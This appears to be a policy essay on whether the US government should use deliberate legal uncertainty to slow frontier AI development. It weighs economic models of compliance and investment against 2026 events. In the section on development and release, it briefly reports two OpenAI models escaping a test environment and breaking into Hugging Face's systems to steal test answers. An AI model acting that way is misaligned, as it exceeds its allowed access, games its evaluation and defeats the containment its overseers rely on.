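# Whether the US Government Should Use Legal Uncertainty to Deter the Development of New AI Models

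## What the proposal is and what it would change

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many people, including some who build these models, think they are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them, and want the US government to be able to slow their development. Congress has passed no law for that purpose. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, so officials who want to restrain an AI company have to improvise with other powers. One is export control, which requires government permission before goods, software or technology reach foreigners.

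When the government improvises, companies are unsure where they stand. Under the proposal, the government would deliberately create legal uncertainty, or decline to clear it up, so that companies hesitate to build the next frontier model. Legal uncertainty means that a company cannot tell in advance whether an act is lawful or what the government will do about it.

The case for the proposal is that companies spend much of the money for a new model on chips, data centers and months of training before the model earns anything, and they cannot recover all of it if officials later forbid the sale. Officials can therefore deter development without forbidding anything, as long as a company's board thinks a ban is possible when it decides whether to approve a training run. A worried board can delay the run until the government's intentions are clearer, approve a smaller model that is less likely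 to attract attention, or drop the plan.

Vagueness also restrains a cautious company more than a published limit would, because a company that has to guess where the limit is will stop well short of it instead of building right up to it. And officials can start immediately, without waiting for Congress or first deciding which capabilities are dangerous.

### Four policies that are easy to confuse

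*To Build or Not to Build? (2026)*, which catalogs why organizations abandon AI systems or never start them, groups under a single heading outright bans, costly compliance duties, unclear guidance and the fear of lawsuits. Any of these can stop a project, but they are different policies for a government deciding what to do, and it matters a good deal whether the government caused the confusion on purpose.

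Some prominent scholars have defended the same policy of deliberate uncertainty in tax law. They argued that it could lead people to report more tax, since a taxpayer who cannot tell whether the authorities will accept a deduction may decide not to claim it. Osofsky (2011), in *The Case Against Strategic Tax Law Uncertainty*, thought it might have the opposite effect and lower revenue. *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article on how the US tax agency treats financial derivatives, also favors clear rules, arguing that vagueness is unfair to people who are planning their taxes legitimately. But it concedes that clear rules "almost always invite new forms of tax planning."

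Tolerated uncertainty arises when a government leaves a legal question open without meaning to deter anyone. British copyright law is an example. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that copyright already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, and gave this as a reason not to write a new law against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Lawyers interviewed for *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) were less sure. John Buyers thought Narayan had overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Gregor Schmid knew of no leading case. The closest was a suit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, but Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that it had no evidence that the training took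 place in Britain. Narayan comes close to treating an untested law as a way to restrain AI, but he described the law as settled and also wants Britain to build its own AI capacity.

A restriction can be much harsher than either of these and still be clear. Some campaigners would ban the training of any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or seems likely to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI. Leading models passed that score years ago, so the ban would be severe. But a company could work out, before spending much, whether the ban would cover a planned model.

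Under liability for harm, a company may build what it likes and pays only if someone is injured, such as a patient harmed by its diagnostic system. The amount may be hard to predict. Deliberate legal uncertainty would burden companies whose models never hurt anyone as much as those whose models do.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The proposal relies on a distinction that economists have drawn for a century. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Lawsky (2013), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Tax*, applied the distinction to law, using a pair of dice as an example. If tax officials rolled two dice for each taxpayer and audited those who got two sixes, a taxpayer would not know the result in advance but would know the odds, 1 in 36. Real taxpayers know neither the chance of an audit nor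 the chance that their reading of the law is right.

The same difference would matter to an AI company. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion and that the finished model will bring in $1.5 billion if the government allows its release and nothing if it does not. The company breaks even when the chance of refusal is one in three. If the company knows that the chance is 20 percent, its expected profit is $200 million, and it trains the model, treating the risk of refusal as one more cost. If it knows only that the chance is between 5 and 60 percent, the expected result ranges from a gain of $425 million to a loss of $400 million, and the company can't tell whether to expect a profit.

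Many people avoid that kind of choice. The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, and *Tax policy colloquium week 11* (Shaviro, 2013) discusses it in connection with Lawsky's paper. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they have to bet on red or on black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both choices, because the urn would have to hold fewer than 50 balls of each color. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

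The proposal works only if company boards behave like Ellsberg's bettors, and they may not. A founder who is confident of persuading the government will assume odds near 5 percent and go ahead. Companies also learn something about the odds every time officials allow or block a model. Officials would have to remain unpredictable to keep the uncertainty from gradually becoming ordinary risk.

### Development and release

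Development means training and improving a model inside a company, whether or not outsiders ever use it. Release means making it available to customers or the public. Most of the ways a government can frighten an AI company affect release, because companies need to release models to sell them. But people who want AI slowed are often more worried about development.

A company that cannot sell a model can still use it for its own research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An unreleased model can therefore help build its successor. Suppose the blocked model in the example above is worth $700 million to its maker as an internal tool. The company will now go ahead if the chance of refusal is below 62.5 percent, instead of only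 below 33 percent.

An unreleased model can also do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so doubt about whether the government would allow its sale could hardly have discouraged anyone from building it.

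To deter development, officials would have to make companies unsure whether they could legally train models or use them internally. The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models did this to a small extent, since it covered the company's own foreign employees as well as its customers. A legal threat that applied only to release could make safety worse if it left the most capable models running inside companies where no outsider could examine them.

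### Who wants AI slowed, and what they ask for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers the next day, and Willison (2026) quoted a figure of 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. An early tally based on LinkedIn employee numbers estimated that only 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

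The signers mainly worry that AI systems will soon do most of the work of designing better AI systems, and that progress will then be faster than people can understand or control the results. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared this to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The signers also say that no company or country can easily slow down while its competitors carry on. Anthropic had taken the same position in a June essay, summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The company wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that it would not pause by itself and let the least cautious developers catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need for pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast more capable models arrive.

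The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask it to make companies fear the law, or ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for one, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. Experts who spoke to Nolan said the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Deliberate legal uncertainty would provide none of this. A company that held back because it was nervous could not check that its rivals were nervous too, so the competitive pressure that the signers complain about would remain.

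### Who comes nearest to the proposal

The strict version of the proposal, in which the government keeps the law unclear in order to slow AI, has few published defenders, but several people hold similar views.

One participant in an online forum discussion about AI risk argued for slowing AI through laws that already exist. A general-purpose system can break many of them. A chatbot that answers questions about symptoms may violate medical privacy rules, and one that gives legal or financial advice may be practicing a profession without a license. Members of those professions have money, lawyers and a strong motive to sue. Legal exposure grows with each new use and each new country. On this view, campaigners should look for violations and use them as leverage instead of waiting for new regulation.

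A lawyer in the same discussion disputed much of this. The main US medical privacy rules bind only certain kinds of organization, the lawyer wrote, and companies stay out of countries whose laws they dislike. Courts do not generally hold a toolmaker responsible when a customer breaks the law with the tool, and much of the advice would come from other firms that license the technology. The first writer conceded that the idea was half-baked. Elsewhere on the forums, a critic of similar lawsuits over pollution and labor argued that they target the wrong thing, because a model trained on coal power is no more dangerous than one trained on nuclear power. Laws that apply only after harm occurs also suit AI badly if a model might become dangerous suddenly, while it is still in the laboratory. The plan relies on private plaintiffs. It would probably make companies less certain of their legal position,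 but it does not require the government to keep anything vague.

Another forum participant, whose work had involved Japan's tax authority, made a suggestion closer to this proposal. The participant said that Japanese tax officials draw ambiguous lines and decide case by case whether a company has violated the spirit of the law, and that an AI authority could enforce a ban on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), in the same way. However, that approach would still involve an actual ban, with only its limits left vague, and the Japanese officials reduce the uncertainty by publishing answers to companies' questions.

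Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* conceded that an export control "can buy friction and time," but opposed the June 2026 order because "friction is not safety." In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) predicted the effect the proposal is meant to have, writing that unexplained controls "will make companies slow-walk new models." They objected to that effect and want Congress to pass a statute with clear standards. Even people who would welcome a slowdown had reasons to dislike the order. The forum post *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* describes the hope that a safety-minded company would gain a real lead and use it to slow down, but the order hit Anthropic, which had just pulled ahead.

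### What would have to be true

The proposal succeeds only if five claims are all true. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent.

1. Companies take the threat seriously enough to change their plans. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, report that unclear rules delay investment more consistently than rules as such do. They find the effect especially in smaller firms, which the leading AI developers are not.
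2. They respond by developing less. They might instead move training abroad or keep finished models for internal use. They might also simply guess wrong. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a rule with its central term undefined would lead some companies to do more than it required and others to break it by accident.
3. Rivals do not fill the gap. American developers and officials fear that China would. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* offers one answer, a bargain in which the United States stops trying to hold back Chinese AI and both countries agree to pace the frontier. It is hard to see how a government could offer China matching restraint while refusing to tell its own companies what the restraint was.
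4. Courts allow it. The Constitution requires fair notice, meaning that people must be able to find out what a law forbids before the government punishes them for breaking it. Officials who admitted that they were withholding this knowledge on purpose would have a difficult case to argue.
5. No clearer tool does better. Published pacing rules might produce the same delay without the guesswork. Hernandez, in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, writes as a lawyer about how to make a ban on AGI work, and thinks that fuzzy definitions would defeat it because companies would find ways around them. She wants crisp thresholds, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for crossing them.

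## How unclear rules and penalties change a company's behavior

A company that does not know how much caution the law requires still has to decide how cautious to be. Extra caution costs money but lowers the chance of a penalty, so the company will add more as long as the reduced risk is worth more than the added caution costs. The standard model of this choice comes from Craswell and Calfee's *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984). Their *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) sets out the mathematics, using the example of a railroad whose sparks can set fire to neighboring fields.

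Let x be the risk of fire that the railroad creates. The railroad gains B(x) by running more trains or spending less on equipment that catches sparks, and its neighbors can expect damage of L(x). A court will make the railroad pay for the damage if it decides that x was unreasonably high, but the railroad cannot know in advance where the court will draw the line. F(x) is the chance that the line turns out to be below x. The railroad's expected profit is then

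B(x) − F(x)L(x)

and it picks the x that makes this as large as possible. The best risk for society, x\*, is the point where a little more risk would add exactly as much damage as profit. If the railroad starts from there and adds a little risk, its expected profit changes at the rate

[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)

where a prime mark means the rate at which something changes as x rises. If the result is positive, the railroad will take more risk than is good for society, and if it is negative, less. The part before the minus sign is the extra damage that the railroad expects to get away with, since the court may find it blameless. The part after the minus sign is a reason for caution: more risk makes it likelier that the railroad will have to pay the whole bill instead of nothing.

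Legal uncertainty therefore gives a company some reasons to be more careful and others to be less careful. Calfee and Craswell showed that a company may end up too careful or too careless even when a court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

How much uncertainty encourages caution also depends on the size of the penalty for a slight violation. If the railroad had to pay only for damage beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused, a slight violation would cost it almost nothing, and in the model, uncertainty would then only make it less careful. An official who wants to slow AI development through vague rules therefore needs a penalty that is large even for a slight violation, such as refusing to let a company sell a finished AI model.

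### A required delay of unknown length

Calfee and Craswell also considered a fixed fine, which a company pays in full however small the violation. That version suits a rule about delay. Suppose that officials will fine a company $2 billion if it starts training its next model too soon after the last one, and that each month of delay costs the company $200 million. Its expected cost is

(months waited × $200 million) + (chance that the required delay is longer × $2 billion)

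If the company knows that the required delay is 6 months, it will wait 6 months, because waiting costs it $1.2 billion and starting at once costs it the $2 billion fine. It has no reason to wait any longer.

Now suppose the required delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 9 months. Waiting the first 3 months doesn't reduce the chance of a fine. Each month after that costs $200 million but removes one sixth of the chance of a fine, which is worth $333 million. If the company waits more than 3 months, it should therefore wait the full 9, at a total cost of $1.8 billion. That is less than the fine, so the company waits 9 months.

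If the delay could be anywhere from 0 to 12 months, each month of waiting removes only one twelfth of the chance of a $2 billion fine, which saves the company an expected $167 million. Waiting costs $200 million a month, or $2.4 billion for a full year, so the company starts training immediately and pays the fine.

| Required delay | Wait 0 months | Wait 3 | Wait 6 | Wait 9 | Wait 12 | Company's choice |
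|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 months | $2.0bn | $2.6bn | $1.2bn | $1.8bn | $2.4bn | 6 months |
| 3 to 9 months | $2.0bn | $2.6bn | $2.2bn | $1.8bn | $2.4bn | 9 months |
| 0 to 12 months | $2.0bn | $2.1bn | $2.2bn | $2.3bn | $2.4bn | No delay |

The average required delay is 6 months in every row. As officials widen the range around that average, the company waits longer, until the range runs from 2 to 10 months. Waiting 10 months costs $2 billion, the same as the fine, so with any wider range the company stops complying and the rule no longer deters it.

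The pattern doesn't depend on every length being equally likely. If the company's beliefs follow a bell curve centered on 6 months, it waits about 7.7 months with a standard deviation of 1 month, about 8.4 months with a standard deviation of 2 months, and not at all with a standard deviation of 3 months.

A risk-averse board would not make the policy work either. Calfee and Craswell found that risk aversion makes a company more careful when it may have to pay for all the harm it does. But a board that assumes the worst about the range from 0 to 12 will assume that it needs the full 12 months, and it will prefer a certain loss of $2 billion to a certain loss of $2.4 billion.

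Officials could raise the fine. Any fine above $2.4 billion would make the company wait the whole year, so a modest increase would change its delay from nothing to twelve months. But to choose the right figure, officials would have to know what range the company has in mind, which is hard to know when they are deliberately keeping the law unclear to the company. The example also leaves out that the company may have reason to wait because the law could become clearer in the meantime.

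### When companies prefer a vague law

Vagueness can cost companies money without changing their behavior. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) studied how much it costs them, but not whether society gains or loses. Their example is a livestock feedlot that must capture enough waste to avoid counting as a "significant" polluter under the Clean Water Act.

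Suppose that the feedlot captures 60 percent. If it knows that the law requires 50 percent, it faces no penalty. If the regulator is equally likely to settle on 20 percent or 80 percent, the average requirement is still 50 percent, but the feedlot now risks a penalty. It gains nothing from exceeding a 20 percent standard by a wide margin, and it falls short of an 80 percent one. Baker and Raskolnikov assume that regulators mostly pursue the worst offenders, so they set the chance of a penalty equal to the shortfall, which is 20 percent under the stricter standard. Because that standard has a one-in-two chance of applying, the feedlot's risk of a penalty rises from zero to 10 percent. Vagueness costs the feedlot just as much when regulators punish every violation but fine the bigger ones more heavily.

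The result reverses if the feedlot needs permission before it opens and a cautious regulator mainly approves plans that beat the standard comfortably. Suppose the chance of approval equals the margin by which a plan beats the standard. A plan to capture 60 percent has a 10 percent chance if the standard is known to be 50 percent. If the standard is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, the plan has a 40 percent chance under the first and none under the second, or 20 percent overall. The company now prefers the vague law. If AI companies needed government approval to release a model, officials who kept the standard vague to discourage them could instead improve the companies' chances of approval.

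In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, uncertainty about the size of the penalty or the frequency of inspections makes no difference if the average stays the same, unless the company's board dislikes risk. For example, a fine that is equally likely to be $1 billion or $3 billion would produce the same delay as a fine of $2 billion. Officials who only make punishments less predictable may therefore not delay companies any further.

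Companies do seem to dislike vague law. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey in which the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three quarters said yes. But saying yes didn't commit them to paying more, and the answers don't show whether unclear law made them plan their taxes more cautiously. Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) gives some reason to doubt that it did. In its simulations, less uncertainty tended to lead people to take positions that were more clearly legal, whereas the proposal needs more uncertainty to make companies more cautious.

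### Whether vagueness stops the right projects

*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang 2016, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2017) makes the best economic case for some vagueness. In its model, officials can observe some facts about what a company is doing but not how much it stands to gain. If they draw a sharp line, every company below it goes ahead, even those with little to gain, and a heavy enough penalty stops every company above it, even those with the most to gain. If officials blur the line, companies on both sides face some chance of a penalty, so those with little to gain drop out and those with a lot to gain take the risk.

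Lang's example is European competition law, which exempts certain agreements, such as exclusive dealing, between companies with market shares below 30 percent. Companies cannot easily predict how the European Commission will measure the market. A company with a 25 percent share and little to gain from an agreement may therefore abandon it, while one with a 35 percent share and a lot to gain may go ahead. In Lang's numerical examples, the best amount of uncertainty raised social welfare by 30 to 305 percent compared with a perfectly clear rule.

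Other economists have also found that legal uncertainty can have benefits. Katsoulacos and Ulph (2016), in *Regulatory Decision Errors, Legal Uncertainty and Welfare*, found that society can be better off with legal uncertainty than without it, although society is always worse off when regulators make more mistakes. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* argues that uncertainty about a simple standard can improve incentives for people whose compliance costs are unusually high or low, while worsening them for people in the middle.

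Lang's argument works only if harm and profit are unrelated among companies that look the same to officials. That is plausible for exclusive dealing, where two companies of the same size may do similar damage even if one profits more. It is much less plausible for AI, because the ability to write software with little supervision, which customers pay for, would also let AI systems design their own successors. That was the main worry of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter.

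Suppose two models use the same amount of computing power and each faces an expected penalty of $1 billion. A modest model would earn $500 million and do $200 million of harm to other people. A powerful one would earn $5 billion and do $8 billion of harm. The penalty would deter a company from building the modest model, which was worth building, but not the powerful one, which is the kind of model people want Lang's screen to block.

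If the powerful model did only $3 billion of harm, society would be right to allow it. Profitable models may also do a lot of good that their makers are never paid for, and it is unclear how closely profit and danger go together among frontier models. But people who support slowing AI because they think the most capable models are the most dangerous can hardly rely on a screen that favors the most profitable ones.

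Lang also found that uncertainty is sure to help only while it is small. In one version of the model, more uncertainty raises welfare until the uncertain range on each side of the legal line reaches (π − κ)/2γ, where π is the penalty, κ is what it costs the government to impose the penalty, and γ is how fast harm rises with the facts that officials can observe. If danger rises steeply with computing power, γ is large and only a little uncertainty is sure to help. Lang was writing about the uncertainty that laws contain anyway, and wrote, "I do not recommend designing especially ambiguous norms."

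### Threats instead of rules

Officials can also use informal pressure, meaning threats or requests made without a formal rule or order. Wu (2011) defended this approach in *Agency Threats* for industries that are changing quickly. An agency that writes a rule early has to rely on facts it barely understands, and the rule may remain for years after those facts have changed. If the agency does nothing, the industry's practices become settled without public input. Officials can give a speech or send a warning letter quickly, and they can withdraw it if they turn out to be wrong. Frontier AI fits Wu's description of a suitable industry very well.

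But in the threats Wu describes, the agency makes clear what it wants. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms," including a customer's right to use any application. The FCC soon opened an investigation into Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Madison River settled in less than a month, paying $15,000 and admitting nothing.

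A company that receives such a threat knows what officials want and is unsure only whether they will carry the threat out. In the delay example, waiting 6 months costs the company $1.2 billion, which is 60 percent of the $2 billion fine. If officials tell the company to wait 6 months, it will do so if it thinks the chance of the fine is above 60 percent. This supports using informal pressure with a stated aim, but gives little support to keeping the aim obscure.

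*Regulation by Threat* (2017) comes closer to defending the use of legal uncertainty as a deterrent. It concerns the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators that can designate a financial company as a danger to the whole financial system and subject it to costly special rules. The article argues that the council cannot identify precisely which companies are dangerous, but that its broad discretion is still useful because it discourages companies from adopting risky strategies. It recommends such threats where risks are hard to identify and misjudging them would be disastrous, which is how many people would describe frontier AI. But Congress gave the council its power for this purpose, and no federal agency has an equivalent power over AI.

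In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) sharply criticized Wu's essay for presenting a false choice between rules and inaction. Brito argued that an agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops, or begin writing a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. The law also allows emergency rules. He added that officials who know too little to write a good rule can't make a good threat either. Wu had argued that companies are free to ignore a threat, but Brito replied that agencies wouldn't bother to make threats that companies could safely ignore. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has sometimes advised government buyers not to deal with a company that had received a warning letter. When companies tried to challenge such letters in court, the FDA argued that it was too early to sue.

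Brito's main example is Maxfield & Oberton, which two friends founded in 2009 with $2,000 to sell Buckyballs, small magnetic balls meant as a desk toy for adults. Reports then appeared of children swallowing such magnets and suffering blocked intestines. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the company in 2010, the company removed labels that gave a minimum age of 13, warned buyers to keep the magnets away from all children, and held a voluntary recall. In Brito's account, the commission's threats eventually drove the company out of business anyway. The danger to children was real, and the commission may have been right to act, but an official can hardly treat a threat as a low-risk experiment if it can destroy a company before anyone finds out whether it was justified.

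Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, objected instead that agencies come to rely on threats for too long. The FDA used threats to deal with computerized medical devices, then left its early, tentative position in place while computers changed greatly. Cortez preferred the FCC's record because it followed its threats with binding rules, and he would allow threats as a brief step toward binding law. Brito drew the opposite lesson from the FCC episode, since courts repeatedly held that the agency had no authority to impose the kind of rules Powell had in mind.

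A government that took Cortez's advice would have to give up deliberate uncertainty, because turning a threat into a rule tells companies what the law requires. If officials never make the rule, the threat becomes outdated, which is a greater risk for AI because it changes far faster than medical devices did.

Outsiders may not learn of a threat because officials often make threats privately, as Álvarez Ugarte (2026) notes in *Ruling by bullying*. US courts have considered the practice mainly when a company resisted or an affected third party sued, and he describes both as rare. The constitutional limits on threats are therefore of little use to a company that would rather stay on good terms with the government.

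### Designing around a rule

The strongest practical argument for vagueness is that companies can design around a precise rule. Suppose the law bans any training run of more than 10^25 operations, and a company has planned one of 1.1 × 10^25. The company can cut the run by about a tenth and go ahead with a model that is almost as capable and probably almost as dangerous. If the law instead banned "unreasonably dangerous" models, the same cut would hardly change the company's legal position. The company would have to make the model noticeably safer before it could feel much more confident of avoiding a penalty.

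Companies can exploit both clear and vague rules. Even critics of vague tax rules concede that clear ones invite new schemes. But under a vague rule, a company can argue that its AI model was reasonable, and if a court gives it the benefit of the doubt, it can keep building while the government has to prove otherwise. The argument for vagueness therefore assumes that officials will treat doubtful cases as violations and that judges will let them, because otherwise a vague rule is easier to get around than a clear one.

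A government can combine a general norm with specific exceptions, as Lang suggested. These could include safe harbors, which are promises that a company meeting stated conditions will not be held liable. Companies that met the conditions would know they were safe, while others would still have to worry that a clever redesign might not protect them from liability. This would remove much of the uncertainty, but the rest would fall mostly on the projects that officials want to discourage.

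### Companies that cannot pay and companies that can hire lawyers

A penalty deters a company only up to the amount the company could pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) applies this point, made by the economist Steven Shavell, to start-ups that sell legal advice written by AI. A small company can serve thousands of customers cheaply. If a systematic error harms many of them, the damages may be far more than the company is worth, and it has little reason to worry about the part it couldn't pay.

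Vagueness makes the problem worse. In the example with the $2 billion fine, a smaller developer might lose the same $200 million a month by waiting but have only $1.5 billion that the government could take. If it knows that the required delay is 6 months, it waits, because waiting costs $1.2 billion. If the required delay could be anywhere from 3 to 9 months, waiting long enough to be sure of avoiding the fine costs $1.8 billion. That is more than the developer could lose by being fined, so it starts at once, whereas the richer company in the earlier example waited 9 months under the same rule. Raising the fine to $5 billion would not change the smaller developer's decision, because it would still have only $1.5 billion to lose.

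The largest AI companies can pay much bigger fines, though a real catastrophe could cost more than almost any of them could cover. The government can avoid part of this problem by refusing permission to release a model, since it then doesn't have to collect any money. But a start-up that will fail without a successful new model has little to lose, so it may still build one and hope for approval.

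Large companies can also afford better legal advice. *Regulatory Pluralism Empirical Analysis* (2023) argues that informal inquiries by federal agencies disproportionately harm small businesses, which cannot pay for large law firms.

*Regulatory Pluralism Empirical Analysis* reports that the Trump administration issued an executive order in 2019 to try to stop the government from making policy through investigations that give companies no prior notice.

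Good legal advice can make a company more cautious. For example, a large company whose lawyers know the officials involved may be able to narrow the required delay to between 3 and 9 months, while a start-up knows only that it is between 0 and 12 months. If both face the same costs and the same $2 billion fine, the large company would wait 9 months and the start-up would not wait at all.

Even so, large companies can usually bear the expense more easily. A $20 million legal bill could ruin a small developer, but a company that loses $200 million a month by waiting would lose as much in about three days of delay. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, warns that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral about who gains. Arguments for uncertainty deserve the same suspicion, since the companies best able to operate under a vague law include those building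 the most capable models.

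## How unclear future rules change investment in new models

A company may also postpone a project because it expects to know more about the law later. In the examples of fines, the company learned nothing by waiting, but in practice officials or courts may settle a legal question in the meantime. If they settle it unfavorably, a company that has not yet spent its money can cancel the project.

Ben Bernanke, an economist who later chaired the Federal Reserve, worked out when this is worth doing in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a version of the paper in 1983. He assumed that an investor who has spent the money cannot get it back, and that information about the project keeps arriving. In each period the investor either commits or waits. Waiting costs something, such as lost output, while committing carries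 the risk that later news will show it was a mistake. The investor should go ahead only if

cost of waiting > (chance that the next news shows the investment was a mistake) × (average size of the mistake, if it was one)

Good news does not affect the right-hand side, because an investor who turns out to be right loses nothing by having started early. Economists call this the bad news principle, and Bernanke showed that it applies even to people who enjoy gambling. He also showed that it can make sense to start a project with a small expected profit today and postpone one with a very large expected profit.

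Robert Pindyck argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a government that wants more investment should try to keep its policies stable and credible. By the same reasoning, a government that wants less investment in new AI models could deliberately leave its future rules unclear.

### A $5 billion training run

Suppose a company can train a model for $5 billion. The model will be worth $12 billion if the government allows its release and nothing if the government bars it. The company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the government will bar the release. Officials will announce their decision in a year, whether or not the company has trained the model by then. The company's discount rate is 10 percent, so it values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today.

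If the company trains the model now, its expected profit is

0.6 × $12 billion − $5 billion = $2.2 billion

If it waits, it will spend the $5 billion only if officials say yes, so its expected profit is

0.6 × ($12 billion − $5 billion) ÷ 1.1 = $3.8 billion

The company waits, as Bernanke's rule also implies. Training now carries a 40 percent chance of wasting $5 billion, an expected waste of $2 billion, while waiting only delays a probable profit by a year, which costs about $0.4 billion. The company would wait even if the chance of a bar were as low as 12 percent.

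The threat has to be severe to delay training, though. Suppose officials will restrict the model's use instead of barring it, with a 60 percent chance of a light restriction that leaves the model worth $8 billion and a 40 percent chance of a stricter one that leaves it worth $6 billion. The average value is still $7.2 billion, so training now is still worth $2.2 billion. But the company would want to train the model under either restriction, so it has no reason to wait for the decision. Vague threats of moderate restrictions would reduce its profits without delaying training. In a related result, Maoz's *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* found that a change affecting only high profits can leave the point at which a firm invests unchanged.

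A company also has less reason to wait if it could use a barred model internally. In the example, it trains immediately if internal use would be worth more than about $4 billion, even though that amount would not cover the cost of training.

In June 2026, while the export-control order was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, observers disagreed about how far doubts about release were slowing the development of new models. Dean Ball of OpenAI assumed that American companies had frozen new public releases. When the economist Kevin Bryan replied that they had not frozen development, Ball agreed and added that development might even go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the exchange in *The Once and Future Fable 4* (2026), thought that doubts about release did "modestly reduce the business case" for development, but not enough to stop companies from pushing as hard as they could.

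A pause in investment may also end in a rush. Bernanke gave the example of an energy-importing country whose suppliers form a cartel. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which will pay very well if the cartel collapses and badly if it lasts, or energy-saving machines, which pay moderately either way. At first they expect the cartel to fail and keep building the first kind. As the cartel survives, they become unsure and build nothing, even though either machine would earn something and idle money earns nothing. Eventually they conclude that the cartel is permanent and spend all the money they have saved on energy-saving machines at once. AI companies that held back for a year could likewise start several large training runs once the government settled the rules. They would have better chips and methods by then, and would make up some of the lost time.

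### If no decision is coming

Now suppose that officials will never say what they intend to allow. The company thinks the chance of a bar will always be 40 percent, and it will find out only when it tries to release the finished model. If it waits a year, it will face the same gamble, worth $2.2 billion ÷ 1.1, or $2 billion in today's money, so it trains the model now. It would drop the project only if the chance of a bar were above about 58 percent, because a 42 percent chance of earning $12 billion barely covers the $5 billion cost.

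Permanent uncertainty therefore acts like a tax. A 40 percent chance of losing all of a model's revenue reduces expected profit by the same amount as a 40 percent tax on that revenue. The company does not train any model that would be worth less than about $8.3 billion if allowed, and it trains the others without delay. Bernanke wrote that uncertainty that is not likely to shrink soon "does not affect the investment decision."

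This is a problem for anyone who hopes to slow AI by keeping the law unclear indefinitely. If the chance of a ban is between about 12 and 58 percent, the company in the example waits if it expects a decision within a year and starts at once if it expects no decision. Officials who want companies to wait therefore have to persuade them that a decision is coming soon.

Officials would not have to promise a decision within the year for certain. If the company loses only the interest by waiting, a one-in-nine chance of a decision in that time is enough to make it wait. But if each year's delay also takes 10 percent off the model's value, a company that plans to train after a year whether or not officials have decided will wait only if the chance of a decision is at least 47 percent. If delay takes 20 percent off, the chance has to be at least 83 percent. If the government kept announcing a decision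 and then postponing it, the chance companies assign to a decision would probably fall below those figures after a few rounds.

If the government reviews finished models one at a time, a company also has to build a model to learn whether officials will accept it. Bernanke mentioned that investing can produce information, which is a reason to go ahead. An AI company might train a model partly to find out what the government will allow, although each company would prefer that a competitor pay to find out.

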